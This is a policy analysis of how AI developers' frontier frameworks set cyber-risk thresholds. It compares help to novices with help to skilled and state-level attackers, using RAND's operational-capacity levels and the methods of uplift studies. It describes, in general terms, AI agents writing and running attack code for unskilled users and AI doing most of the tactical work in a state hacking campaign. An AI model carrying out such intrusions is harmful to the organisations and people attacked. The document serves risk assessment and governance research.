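# Whose attacks count? Unskilled versus skilled and state-level attackers in definitions of AI cyber hazard

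## What uplift means and how attackers are ranked

An AI cyber hazard is a capability of an AI model that could contribute to serious attacks on computer systems. Almost every such capability also helps defenders. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it or an intruder exploit it, so the skill alone does not show that the model is dangerous. AI developers and governments therefore have to decide at what point the skill becomes a hazard, and much of their disagreement arises because they have different attackers in mind. Some think of an untrained person who could not hack anything without AI, while others think of professional criminals or government hackers.

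Developers write their answers into frontier frameworks, which are published policies that say which model capabilities count as severe risks and what the company will do about them. A framework needs thresholds, which are levels of capability, outcome or risk at which the company must test further or add safeguards. Without a threshold, a company would have to judge each new model after building it, when it already has commercial reasons to release it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares several kinds of threshold. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training are easy to measure but track danger poorly. Thresholds based on the likelihood or severity of harm measure the right thing, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Most developers use capability thresholds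 as a compromise, while a few describe a harmful outcome and assess how much the model contributes to it.

Naming an attacker is one way to turn a capability into a hazard. "The model can find flaws in common software" describes a capability. "The model lets a person with no training break into a hospital network" describes a hazard, because it supplies a user, a change in what that user can do, and a victim. The choice of user matters a great deal. A model that patiently explains the basics might transform a beginner's prospects and teach a government team nothing. A model that shortens the search for obscure flaws might save that team months of work, while the beginner would not know what to do with the results. (Developers can also leave the user out, in an actor-neutral definition, which covers only what the model can do or cause.)

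### The ladder of attackers

A ranking that AI researchers have borrowed for this purpose comes from work on a different problem, the theft of AI models. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, sorted hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each level describes the most that an operation of that class can draw on. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reused the same five definitions, which come to this:

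| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget | Existing resources | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks by more experienced ones |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
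| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
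| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND treats the levels as cut-offs along a continuum, with each level including everything below it. OC3 is unusual because it groups criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees, who have far less money and skill but are already inside the organisation. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

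The levels classify operations, so one attacker can appear at several of them. An experienced hacker who sends an untargeted attack to thousands of strangers is running an OC1 operation. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a few priorities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the scale to people who use AI to attack others, and ranks the actors by the highest level of operation they can perform. An OC3 actor, for example, performs OC3 operations at most. To compare what actors can do before and after AI, the label has to reflect what they could do without the model. Otherwise an amateur who achieved OC2 results with a model's help would be relabeled an OC2 actor, and the comparison would not show the improvement.

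Three broader terms correspond roughly to the OC levels. A novice has little or no training in hacking and ranks at or below OC1, since even that level requires some professional expertise. Mid-level attackers have working technical skill but limited resources, and fall at OC2 and across much of OC3. State-level attackers, at OC4 and OC5, are governments' own hacking units and groups with comparable skill, money and time. Security specialists often use the term advanced persistent threat, or APT, for a skilled and well-resourced group, usually state-backed, that stays hidden in a target's systems for long periods.

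The gap between the lowest levels of attacker is already changing. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) points out that unskilled attackers, known as "script kiddies", used to depend on code that better programmers had prepared. By April 2026, an AI agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code could write and run that code on request. RAND's levels measure the people, money and time that go into an operation, which were a fair guide to its results as long as skill was scarce.

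### What stands in an attacker's way

An attack chain is the sequence of steps from choosing a target to achieving the attacker's aim. A common version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: studying the target, preparing the tools, delivering them, exploiting a weakness, installing a foothold, controlling it remotely, and finally stealing, spying or destroying. A stage that is especially slow, expensive or demanding is a bottleneck. Help at a bottleneck can change the result of the attack, while help at a stage the attacker already finds easy mostly saves time.

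Many bottlenecks concern software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists yet, typically because the software's maker does not know about it. Finding one can take an expert months. A known flaw has already been reported, and often the maker has issued a repair, or patch, but attackers can still exploit the flaw on systems where users have not installed it.

A hardened target is a system that its owners patch, monitor and defend to a high standard. An attacker who relies only on known flaws will seldom get far into one. Developers use hardened targets and zero-days as markers of severe capability in their frameworks, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the industry has little agreement on what counts as "best practice" security.

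Complex attacks have long been limited to well-resourced groups because some stages are expensive, but less capable attackers can carry out simple attacks. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several routes to an AI company's secrets feasible even at OC1, including exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

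### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with an AI model than without it. The baseline for this comparison is the tools and knowledge the attacker would have had anyway. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) includes documents, search engines and ordinary software that anyone can already obtain in the baseline, and counts only the advantage over them as uplift. By this definition, a model that recites a public manual provides almost no uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

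Uplift is simple to define, but it is harder to decide what to compare AI use against. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies, experiments that compare people working with and without AI. They found that the resources given to the comparison group varied widely. Some studies allow only basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or alternative software. Paskov and colleagues distinguish this "control condition", which belongs to a single study, from the baseline, the reference point for comparing results between studies or over time.

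The baseline can also shift as models improve. Suppose three models come out in succession, and each raises an attacker's success rate by five percentage points over the one before. A developer that counts the previous model as part of the baseline will find five points of uplift each time and may never reach its threshold, even though the total uplift over a world without AI is fifteen points. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. A company that wants to know what releasing its own model would change has reason to include its rivals' models in the baseline, while a government asking how much AI as a whole has added to the danger should leave them all out.

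Murray and colleagues chose the second kind. Their baseline is a world in which attackers have either no AI or AI too weak to solve the easiest task in the tests they used. They based it on the judgement of security experts and on historical data about attacks, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. The choice of baseline can change the result, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the extra harm from AI-assisted attacks in dollars, repeats its calculation with different baselines.

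The baseline for state-level attackers is partly hidden. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed reported that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also reuse their tools and access, so one more operation costs them much less than developing everything from scratch. An outsider estimating how much a model would help such a group therefore has to guess at the group's existing abilities as well as the gain. Novices' existing abilities are easier to observe, which is one practical reason researchers can say more about them.

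### New abilities and more of the same

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of benefit to attackers. Capability uplift lets an attacker do something they could not do before, such as break into a company for the first time. Throughput uplift lets an attacker do what they already could, but faster, more cheaply or against more targets, as when a gang that used to break into four companies a month now breaks into twelve by the same methods.

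AI often gives novices new capabilities and experts more throughput, but the reverse is also possible. A professional gang gains a capability when a model gets it into a hardened target it could never breach before, and a novice with an autonomous agent may gain throughput. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the extra attacks that AI brings as a fraction of the existing number, but warns that this assumption could fail if software runs attacks at machine speed, because one person could then launch orders of magnitude more attempts than human attackers manage now.

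Murray and colleagues instead divide uplift into efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (reaching larger, more valuable or better-defended victims). Volume uplift is a form of throughput uplift, and target uplift usually involves a new capability. Efficacy uplift does not fit neatly into either category, because an attacker whose success rate rises from 20% to 40% has not exactly gained a new ability or just sped up an old one.

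The boundary between throughput and capability blurs further when the gain in throughput is large, because attackers with limited time and money can then do things that were out of their reach. Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to demand a lot of them. In RAND's terms, an OC4 operation takes up to 100 people working for a year. Ten criminals with a few months to spend might understand every step and still be unable to mount it. A model that did most of the labour would only speed up familiar work, but it would make the attack possible for those ten people.

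### Who gains most depends on the measure

Suppose that a novice and an expert each attempt the same attack, first without a model and then with one. The figures are invented.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the model | 1% | 60% |
| Success rate with the model | 10% | 80% |
| Gain as a ratio | 10 times | 1.33 times |
| Gain in percentage points | 9 | 20 |

The novice gains far more as a ratio, but the expert gains more in percentage points. Over 100 attempts each, the model adds nine successful attacks by the novice and twenty by the expert.

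Each measure can also mislead. A ratio can make a small gain look large when the starting rate is tiny. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is tenfold, but the attacker still fails 999 times in 1,000. Gains in percentage points are limited by the starting rate, so an expert who already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most five points. The difficulty of the task can therefore determine the result. Experts have little room to improve on an easy task, and novices may fail a very hard one with or without help, in which case they show no uplift.

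The ranking can even reverse between a single step and a whole attack. Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker must succeed at every step they model. In an attack with seven independent steps, a model might raise the novice's chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%, and the expert's from 90% to 95%. The novice gains more at each step, both as a ratio and in percentage points. But the novice's chance of completing the attack rises from 0.5⁷, about 0.8%, to 0.6⁷, about 2.8%, while the expert's rises from 0.9⁷, about 48%, to 0.95⁷, about 70%. The novice still gains more as a ratio (3.6 times against 1.5), but gains only 2 percentage points against the expert's 22. Two evaluators who both measure gains in percentage points could therefore accurately report opposite rankings if one tests isolated skills and the other tests complete attacks.

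Researchers who study biological weapons face the same problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that states may receive less relative uplift because they start from a high level, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when specialist staff, private data and advanced facilities are available to exploit them. It proposes reporting uplift separately for each group of users. In cybersecurity, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) does something similar, reporting results by skill tier both in percentage points and as a ratio of speeds.

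Neither measure is enough to determine harm, which also depends on how many attackers try and how much damage each success does. Most frameworks don't specify which measure they use. Developers write that a model must not give "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that they have no shared definition of either word. A company that reads "significant" as a ratio will tend to worry first about novices, while one that counts additional successes per attempt could worry about experts after seeing the same test results.

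## The case for defining the hazard by help to unskilled attackers

Many developers think of a dangerous cyber model as one that turns an unskilled person into a capable attacker. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus among its members, whose cyber thresholds typically include versions of two ideas. The first, "non-expert uplift", is AI "significantly enabling human individuals or groups with limited cybersecurity expertise to conduct sophisticated cyberattacks". The second is autonomous attack, in which an AI system carries out a whole attack without human intervention.

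The Forum printed the thresholds that six members used in January 2026, and only Microsoft's mentions a low-skilled attacker. Amazon's describes a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't specify the attacker, and Meta describes outcomes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar comparison and also puts only Microsoft under "low skilled".

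Microsoft's scale has four levels, and the top three differ in how much damage a low-skilled attacker could do with the model's help. At the medium level, the model helps such an attacker with phishing and similar deception. At the high level, it helps people of low to medium skill mount highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. At the critical level, it gives "meaningful uplift to a low-skilled actor's ability to identify and exploit major vulnerabilities". A model also reaches the critical level if it enables a well-resourced expert to use new and effective strategies against hardened targets.

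Two things may explain why the Forum saw more agreement than the texts contain. First, its report draws on discussions among experts at the member companies, who may have had novices in mind without writing this down. Second, a threshold can cover novices without mentioning them. OpenAI's highest threshold includes a model that can plan and execute new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal", and the user of such a model would need almost no skill. Meta has since become more explicit, and the threat scenarios in its newer framework "distinguish between high- and low-skill actors".

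### A test borrowed from biology

The Frontier Model Forum had already used nearly the same definition for biological weapons. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief that records company policies as of May 2025, describes a consensus threshold for AI that significantly enables people with "limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The cyber report replaces "scientific" with "cybersecurity" and names a different harmful act. It also drops the original's comparison of the model's help with other available resources, which remains only in the Forum's advice on testing.

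In biology, unlike in cybersecurity, the companies did write the novice into their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collects the wording of twelve developers. Eight of them describe an attacker for biological weapons:

| Developer | Least capable attacker described for biological weapons | Attacker described for cyberattacks |
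|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not a subject expert | A moderately skilled person |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | None |
| G42 | A person with only introductory biology experience | None |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | None |
| Magic | A non-expert | An expert; a talented computer science undergraduate |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | None |
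| Microsoft | A low-skilled person | A low-skilled person; a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | None |

All eight describe someone with little skill or few resources when writing about biology, but only Microsoft does so for hacking. Magic's undergraduate has three months and $1 million of computing power, which is more than a novice would usually have. The Forum's phrase therefore describes the biological thresholds well but the cyber thresholds only loosely.

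Developers outside the Forum give the novice test little more support. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, refers on its website only to "enabling automated cyberattacks". xAI (2025) warned that advanced models "could lower the barrier to entry for bad actors" seeking biological, cyber or other weapons. Its June 2026 framework mentions "reduced barriers for less sophisticated actors", but the same sentence also covers faster operations by APTs. Both xAI passages describe a risk without setting a threshold.

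The remaining three take other approaches. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) defines cyber offence as the use of AI to discover or exploit vulnerabilities, whoever the user is. Cohere (2025), which sells mainly to businesses, lists malware as a possible misuse but rates it unlikely because its customers control what their employees do. Cohere also doubts the research behind biological thresholds, arguing that existing studies look at access to information and neglect the other steps that lead to harm. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) classifies risks by who suffers them, such as users or the wider public, and sets no cyber threshold.

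### What changes when the weapon is software

Part of the reasoning about biological hazards applies readily to cyber hazards. In both fields, a person with harmful aims may fail for lack of expertise, and a model can supply the explanations and troubleshooting that used to require an expert. Both of the Forum's documents describe the danger as a model reducing the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker would normally need.

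In one respect, the novice test suits hacking better than biology, because fewer obstacles remain once a model has supplied the skill. The Forum's biosafety brief says that information alone may not be enough to make a biological weapon, because the attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. A hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. Software written by a model can itself be the weapon, and an AI agent can run it.

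It also means that a novice may not have to learn anything. In biology, a developer can ask whether the model teaches a beginner well enough to do the work, but in hacking the model may do the work itself. The Forum proposes one list of warning signs for both of its cyber thresholds, and three of the five items cover a model that can "assist with or autonomously" perform a task. Help to novices and autonomous attack are separate concepts, but a sufficiently capable agent could provide both.

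Biological and cyber attacks by beginners differ most in severity. A beginner who made a pandemic agent could kill a great many people with a single success, so even one is a reason for alarm, whereas a beginner who breaks into a poorly defended company usually causes a loss that the company can survive. Targets where one attack could do exceptional damage have further protections. Ersin Uzun, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the Rochester Institute of Technology, says in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* that attacking industrial control systems requires deep knowledge of the particular site. He thinks AI tools alone may lack that knowledge, although elite criminals can obtain it. He expects more AI-driven attacks on such systems.

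Unlike the biological case, the case for worrying about novice hackers therefore holds only if a great many novices succeed or the model is good enough to get a novice into a well-protected target.

### Why unskilled attackers matter

Most people cannot hack, so most people who would like to do harm by hacking are unable to. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would attack a hospital's computers if they knew how (the figures are invented). A country of 300 million would then have 3,000 willing attackers, of whom only two would be among its 200,000 security specialists. If a model gave even a tenth of the 3,000 the ability, it would raise the number of capable attackers from two to about 300, although each new attacker might be less skilled than a specialist.

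*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (Barrett et al., 2025) treats the number of attackers as a separate factor from the frequency, success rate and harm of their attacks. An experiment that measures how well one person performs with a model cannot show how many people would start attempting attacks.

The example assumes that specialists are no more inclined to crime than anyone else. But some people learn to hack because they intend to steal, so there are more skilled criminals than the example implies. This narrows the gap between the two groups but probably does not close it, because most people with a passing wish to do harm never make the effort to learn to hack.

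In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, because a person who could do something difficult had learned how to do it. Computers separated them. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but whatever they could do came from their own skill. Script kiddies had the ability without the skill, because they used tools that other people had written. As those tools spread and improved, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier expects AI to widen the gap dramatically, since models can now break into networks with little detailed direction.

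Schneier also suggests why the need for skill used to protect people from attacks. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy bridges, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He credits long professional training, which also instils a moral code. People with ability but no skill often belong to no professional community and don't feel bound by its rules. If he is right, AI will make capable attackers more numerous and, on average, less restrained.

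The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a hacker needs no licence or supervised training. Many hackers teach themselves, and some learn from criminals. But learning still takes time, in which a person with a grudge may calm down, lose interest or find legitimate work. A model that reduces years of study to an afternoon removes that delay, even for people who would never have been taught ethics.

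Novices may also be harder to deter. A government that sponsors an attack risks sanctions or retaliation, and the Forum suggests that the most skilled groups may pay more attention to international norms. An established gang has an income to protect. A teenager acting alone may have none of these concerns, and police have little reason to watch someone with no criminal record or known criminal contacts.

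A single novice may well be easier to catch after an attack than a professional. Uzun describes common AI attack tools as blunt instruments that produce bursts of unusual activity, unlike the stealthy work of an APT. The difficulty for the police is that there are many cases, and one arrest does nothing to stop unconnected strangers from trying the same thing. Unskilled attackers can also succeed. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, also quoted in Communications of the ACM, cites the groups Lapsus$ and Killnet as successful script kiddies, whose young or less knowledgeable members relied on deception and on flooding websites with traffic.

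Another reason to focus on novices is that a developer's safeguards could prevent their attacks but would only delay those of experts. A novice has no other source of skill, so if a model refuses to help, the attack may never happen. A government's hacking unit that is refused help loses some time and does the work itself.

The main difficulty for this argument is that safeguards on a company's model hold back novices only until a comparable open model appears. In his essay, Schneier expects people to pass around open models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, just as script kiddies passed around hacking tools. In his view, even instructing commercial models to report malicious users would gain "a few months at best". That delay may still be valuable if software makers use it to repair their products. A threshold based on novices can also serve as a warning to everyone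 else that similar help will soon be freely available, though researchers who believe that experts gain first would expect the warning to come late.

### Attack tools were already for sale

Critics of the novice test can object that unskilled people never needed AI, because they could buy or rent the tools and skills they lacked. Criminal programmers have long leased ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to customers who could not have written it. If this market counts as part of what a novice can do without AI, a model that writes similar software adds little. Communications of the ACM describes AI-powered attack tools as "often turnkey solutions", which could also describe the products criminals sold before.

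A ready-made tool does only what its author designed it to do. If the target runs different software, or the tool stops with an error, a user who does not understand it is stuck. A model can read the error, change the code and try again. Sperisen and colleagues report that hacking exercises that novices found very difficult with the chatbots of August 2025 now take a person without expertise less than an hour with an AI agent. Subscribing to a chatbot is also much less trouble than buying a tool, which requires money and criminal contacts and carries the risk of meeting a swindler or an undercover officer.

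The objection is still strong for attacks that criminals already sell cheaply, such as flooding a website with traffic or sending phishing messages in bulk. It is much weaker for attacks that are expensive or that nobody sells. Meta's 2025 framework makes a similar distinction. Two of its three outcomes involve automated attacks that cost "significantly less than cost of services on black market" or take little time, and the third involves automated scams that undercut the same market. Amazon counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which leaves unclear whether the baseline includes illegal services.

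A definition based on novices can meet this objection by setting a high enough baseline. The baseline should be a beginner with $1,000 to spend on illegal services, the budget at RAND's lowest level, rather than one with only a search engine. Its date also matters, because criminals are building AI into the tools they sell. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's earlier policy used the online resources of 2023. But none of the cyber thresholds that METR collected specifies a year.

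### How much help is "significant"

A second objection is that nobody has agreed how much help to a novice is too much. Jackson and colleagues consider words such as "meaningful" and "significant" too vague for decisions about developing and releasing models, and warn that thresholds built on them could keep shifting as AI improves. They found few numerical thresholds. Magic's refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. In a 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but it later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

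Neither number would work for novices. Both compare the effort an operation takes with the model to the effort it took before, and a person who could not have carried out the attack with the resources they had has no earlier effort to compare. Magic applies its tenfold figure to an expert.

Help to novices needs a different measure, such as the share of untrained people who complete a specified attack within a set time. This makes the objection easier to answer for novices than for experts, because researchers can recruit beginners and see whether they succeed, as Aguirre and colleagues did when they included less skilled people among their 157 participants. Anthropic defined its earlier biological threshold precisely. It assumed an attacker with a basic science background, funding, up to a year to spend and no specialised expertise at the start, and it compared full access to the model with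 the online resources available in 2023. No developer in METR's collection describes a novice hacker in comparable detail.

The developers would also have to agree on who counts as a novice. In their biological thresholds, Anthropic treats an undergraduate science degree as a "basic" background, while Microsoft gives a science education as an example of medium skill. The same graduate could therefore count toward the novice threshold at one company but not at the other.

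Even an exact measure of one novice's gain would not show how many successful attacks a model would add. Suppose a model raises each novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%. A trial with a hundred participants would probably miss the difference, yet the model would add 3,000 successful attacks if 300,000 novices each tried once. The Forum leaves open whether to judge uplift by its cumulative effect on many novices or by what it enables a single attacker to achieve. A developer can estimate a single attacker's gain before releasing a model, but testing the model can't establish the cumulative effect, because that also depends on how many people decide to try.

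## The case for defining the hazard by help to skilled and state-level attackers

A definition based on novices leaves out the attackers who may be able to do the most harm. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that its members' frameworks generally contain no threshold for what skilled, well-resourced groups such as APTs could do with a model. It adds that these groups "may receive less immediate value from these tools", in which case the omission may do little damage. But if skilled attackers gain as much as novices, or gain sooner, a developer that watches only for help to novices could release a dangerous model that doesn't cross its threshold.

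### Which frameworks name experts or states

Microsoft comes closest to filling the gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates each model low, medium, high or critical for each kind of risk. Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review, and Microsoft must either add enough safeguards to bring the risk down to medium or pause the work. The table compares the levels for hacking with those for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

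| Level | Hacking | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model can gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | The model gives no answer, or only public information |
| Medium | A low-skilled attacker gets help with simple phishing and similar deception | An expert gets some help with a known weapon |
| High | A low-to-medium-skilled attacker gets meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | An expert gets meaningful help with a new weapon, or a medium-skilled person with a known one |
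| Critical | A low-skilled attacker gets meaningful help to find and exploit major flaws, or a well-resourced expert can use new and effective strategies against hardened targets | An expert gets meaningful help with a highly dangerous new weapon, or a low-skilled person finds a known one much easier to make and use |

The two columns list attackers in opposite orders. For CBRN weapons, help to an expert counts from the medium level upwards, while the low-skilled person appears only at critical. For hacking, the low-skilled attacker appears at medium and the expert only at critical. So a model that gives a trained biologist some help with a known weapon reaches medium, but similar help to a government hacker with a familiar kind of intrusion would not by itself put a model at any level.

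Microsoft also defines the expert hacker narrowly, requiring "novel and effective" strategies and hardened targets. A model that let a state unit run five times as many ordinary intrusions would not qualify. It might still reach the high level, because an ability that helps an expert will often help a medium-skilled attacker too. This exclusion matters most for abilities that only an expert can use. Microsoft's February 2026 revision left the hacking levels unchanged from the first edition of the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025).

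Of the other eleven frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, only the one from Magic, a company that builds coding models, names an expert hacker. A model can reach Magic's tenfold cost threshold even if the expert does nothing new with it. Magic also lists access to a major government's classified information, which suggests a state-level attacker without naming one. Meta refers to experts only to measure difficulty. One of its outcomes covers flaws that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find, regardless of who uses the model. xAI mentions APTs only when describing a risk.

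Anthropic has moved hacking out of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect in July has no entry for hacking in its table of thresholds. Anthropic assesses cyber offence in a separate framework, which it published to comply with a California law. The safety policy does cover powerful attackers in other fields. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons assumes a "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities.

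The same policy recommends what developers should do once AI can replace Anthropic's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. They should make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing a model would make any user much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This applies to all users, "including those backed by top-tier states", but it covers hacking only if the result would be catastrophic. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

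Developers have paid more attention to expert attackers in biology than in hacking. Five of the companies in METR's collection (Anthropic, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) described experts or state programmes in their biological thresholds. Meta includes a group with extensive resources that can "meaningfully accelerate" work on a new biological agent. In March 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs", and its examples included "substantially accelerating existing processes". Anthropic has since replaced that threshold. Both companies had accepted that making an expert faster can be a hazard in itself, but neither wrote that idea into a threshold for hacking.

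State hackers do appear elsewhere in the frameworks, as people who might steal a model. Anthropic's plans for automated research include projects to protect its systems against "the world's best-resourced attackers". A developer that expects a government to steal its model has reason to consider what that government would do with it.

### What a skilled attacker adds to a model

A skilled attacker can tell when a model is wrong. In early 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11 on its own. It often failed because of small mistakes, such as using the wrong option in a command, inventing a setting that did not exist, or repeatedly trying slight variations of an approach that was not working. An experienced hacker would notice many of these mistakes at once and redirect the model, while a beginner might not realise anything had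 gone wrong.

That model is long out of date, and current ones need much less correction of this kind. The expert's judgement still matters for larger questions, such as whether a flaw is worth exploiting, whether the victim has noticed the intrusion, and whether a stolen file is valuable. But the expert's advantage shrinks as models improve, and would disappear for any attack a model could reliably complete by itself.

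Skilled groups also have things that a model cannot supply. Rodriguez and colleagues list time, expertise, tools and infrastructure as the traditional requirements of an advanced attack. AI can provide much of the expertise and labour and some of the tools, but not a spy inside the target organisation, access that an agency gained years ago, or a government that will protect the hackers from arrest. If an operation needs all of these, a novice who gains only the skill still cannot carry it out, while a state that lacks only enough skilled staff can use the model's help immediately.

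This argument applies to complex operations. Extorting money from a small company requires no spies or legal protection, and anyone can rent the servers. A novice may lack only the skill for that crime, and so could gain more from AI help than a state could.

Staff time is often what limits a skilled group. RAND estimated that even the leading cyber powers reserve their largest operations, which can occupy 1,000 people, for a few top priorities. A government can't quickly hire more people of that quality, because they take years to train. If a model did 80% of the work in each operation, the same staff could run five times as many. At 90%, they could run ten times as many. (The multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the work the model does.)

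These shares are plausible. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report on AI systems that can run cyber operations on their own, cites Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a probable Chinese state campaign against about 30 targets. The estimate does not show that the group became five to ten times as productive. People still had to choose the targets and build the system that directed the AI, and the tasks they kept may have been the slowest.

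If AI frees up staff time, a state can attack victims that were not worth the effort before. A regional water company or a small supplier to a weapons manufacturer may have escaped attention mainly because skilled hackers were busy elsewhere. Its defences might stop an amateur but not a professional. If professionals now have time to attack it, its risk rises sharply even though no one new has learned to hack. A threshold based on help to novices would not cover this increase in risk.

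States may also gain more from AI than novices do, because they can buy more computing power. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that automated discovery of software flaws could favour nations with a lot of it. The search once depended on a few gifted people, but a government could now run many copies of a model at once. A novice with an ordinary subscription would have the same model but could search far less software.

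Finding flaws faster is especially useful to an attacker when defenders fix them slowly. IAPS cites a 2024 survey in which only 15% of organisations with industrial control systems installed patches at least monthly. Many blamed a lack of staff or the cost of stopping their equipment. A state that found flaws faster than these organisations could fix them would have a growing number of ways in, and could save some for a crisis.

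### Whether a test based on novices comes too late

Another argument, from the debate about biological weapons, is that watching skilled attackers may give an earlier warning. A trained biologist can benefit from an unreliable model because they know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and need help with only a few difficult steps. A beginner needs help with nearly every step, so the model must be good at all of them. Experts should therefore benefit first. A developer whose threshold is success by beginners might release several increasingly capable models, each already useful to dangerous experts, before any model crosses it.

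OpenAI's assessments of its own models followed this order. METR reports that the company rated o1-preview, released in September 2024, as a medium biological risk because it could help experts plan how to produce known threats. OpenAI later judged that models like deep research, released in February 2025, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Going by the release dates, the expert test gave about five months' warning. This is one case based on one company's judgement, but it shows that the two kinds of help can arrive at different times.

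Whether the same is true of hacking depends partly on which attacks the test covers. Nobody can make a pandemic agent easily, but many cyberattacks are easy, and experts can already do them without AI. If the test is to write convincing phishing messages, novices may pass it before experts have gained anything of value. The Forum's definition concerns "sophisticated cyberattacks", and an unreliable model is more likely to help experts with these before it helps novices.

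The delay between when experts can use an AI capability and when novices can also has to be long enough for a developer to act. The rapid gains that Sperisen and colleagues reported among novices suggest that AI agents may be shortening this delay. When an agent can carry out a whole attack, experts and novices may both be able to use it on the day it is released. A longer delay is more likely for attacks on hardened targets, because agents may still need expert direction for those after they can attack easier targets alone.

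Developers would also have to be able to measure how much a model helps experts. They could not expect state hackers to take part in a trial, so they would have to recruit professional security testers instead. The testers would lack a state unit's private tools and stolen access, so the results could overstate or understate the model's help to a state. For example, a model might save a tester weeks by writing a tool that a state already has, or it might find a way into a system that only a state is in a position to exploit.

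Finally, the test must separate dangerous help from ordinary usefulness. Professional hackers write a lot of software, so any good coding assistant makes them more productive. A test that counted every productivity gain would flag almost every new model, and developers would soon ignore it. The test therefore needs a demanding standard, such as a large drop in the time needed to break into a hardened target.

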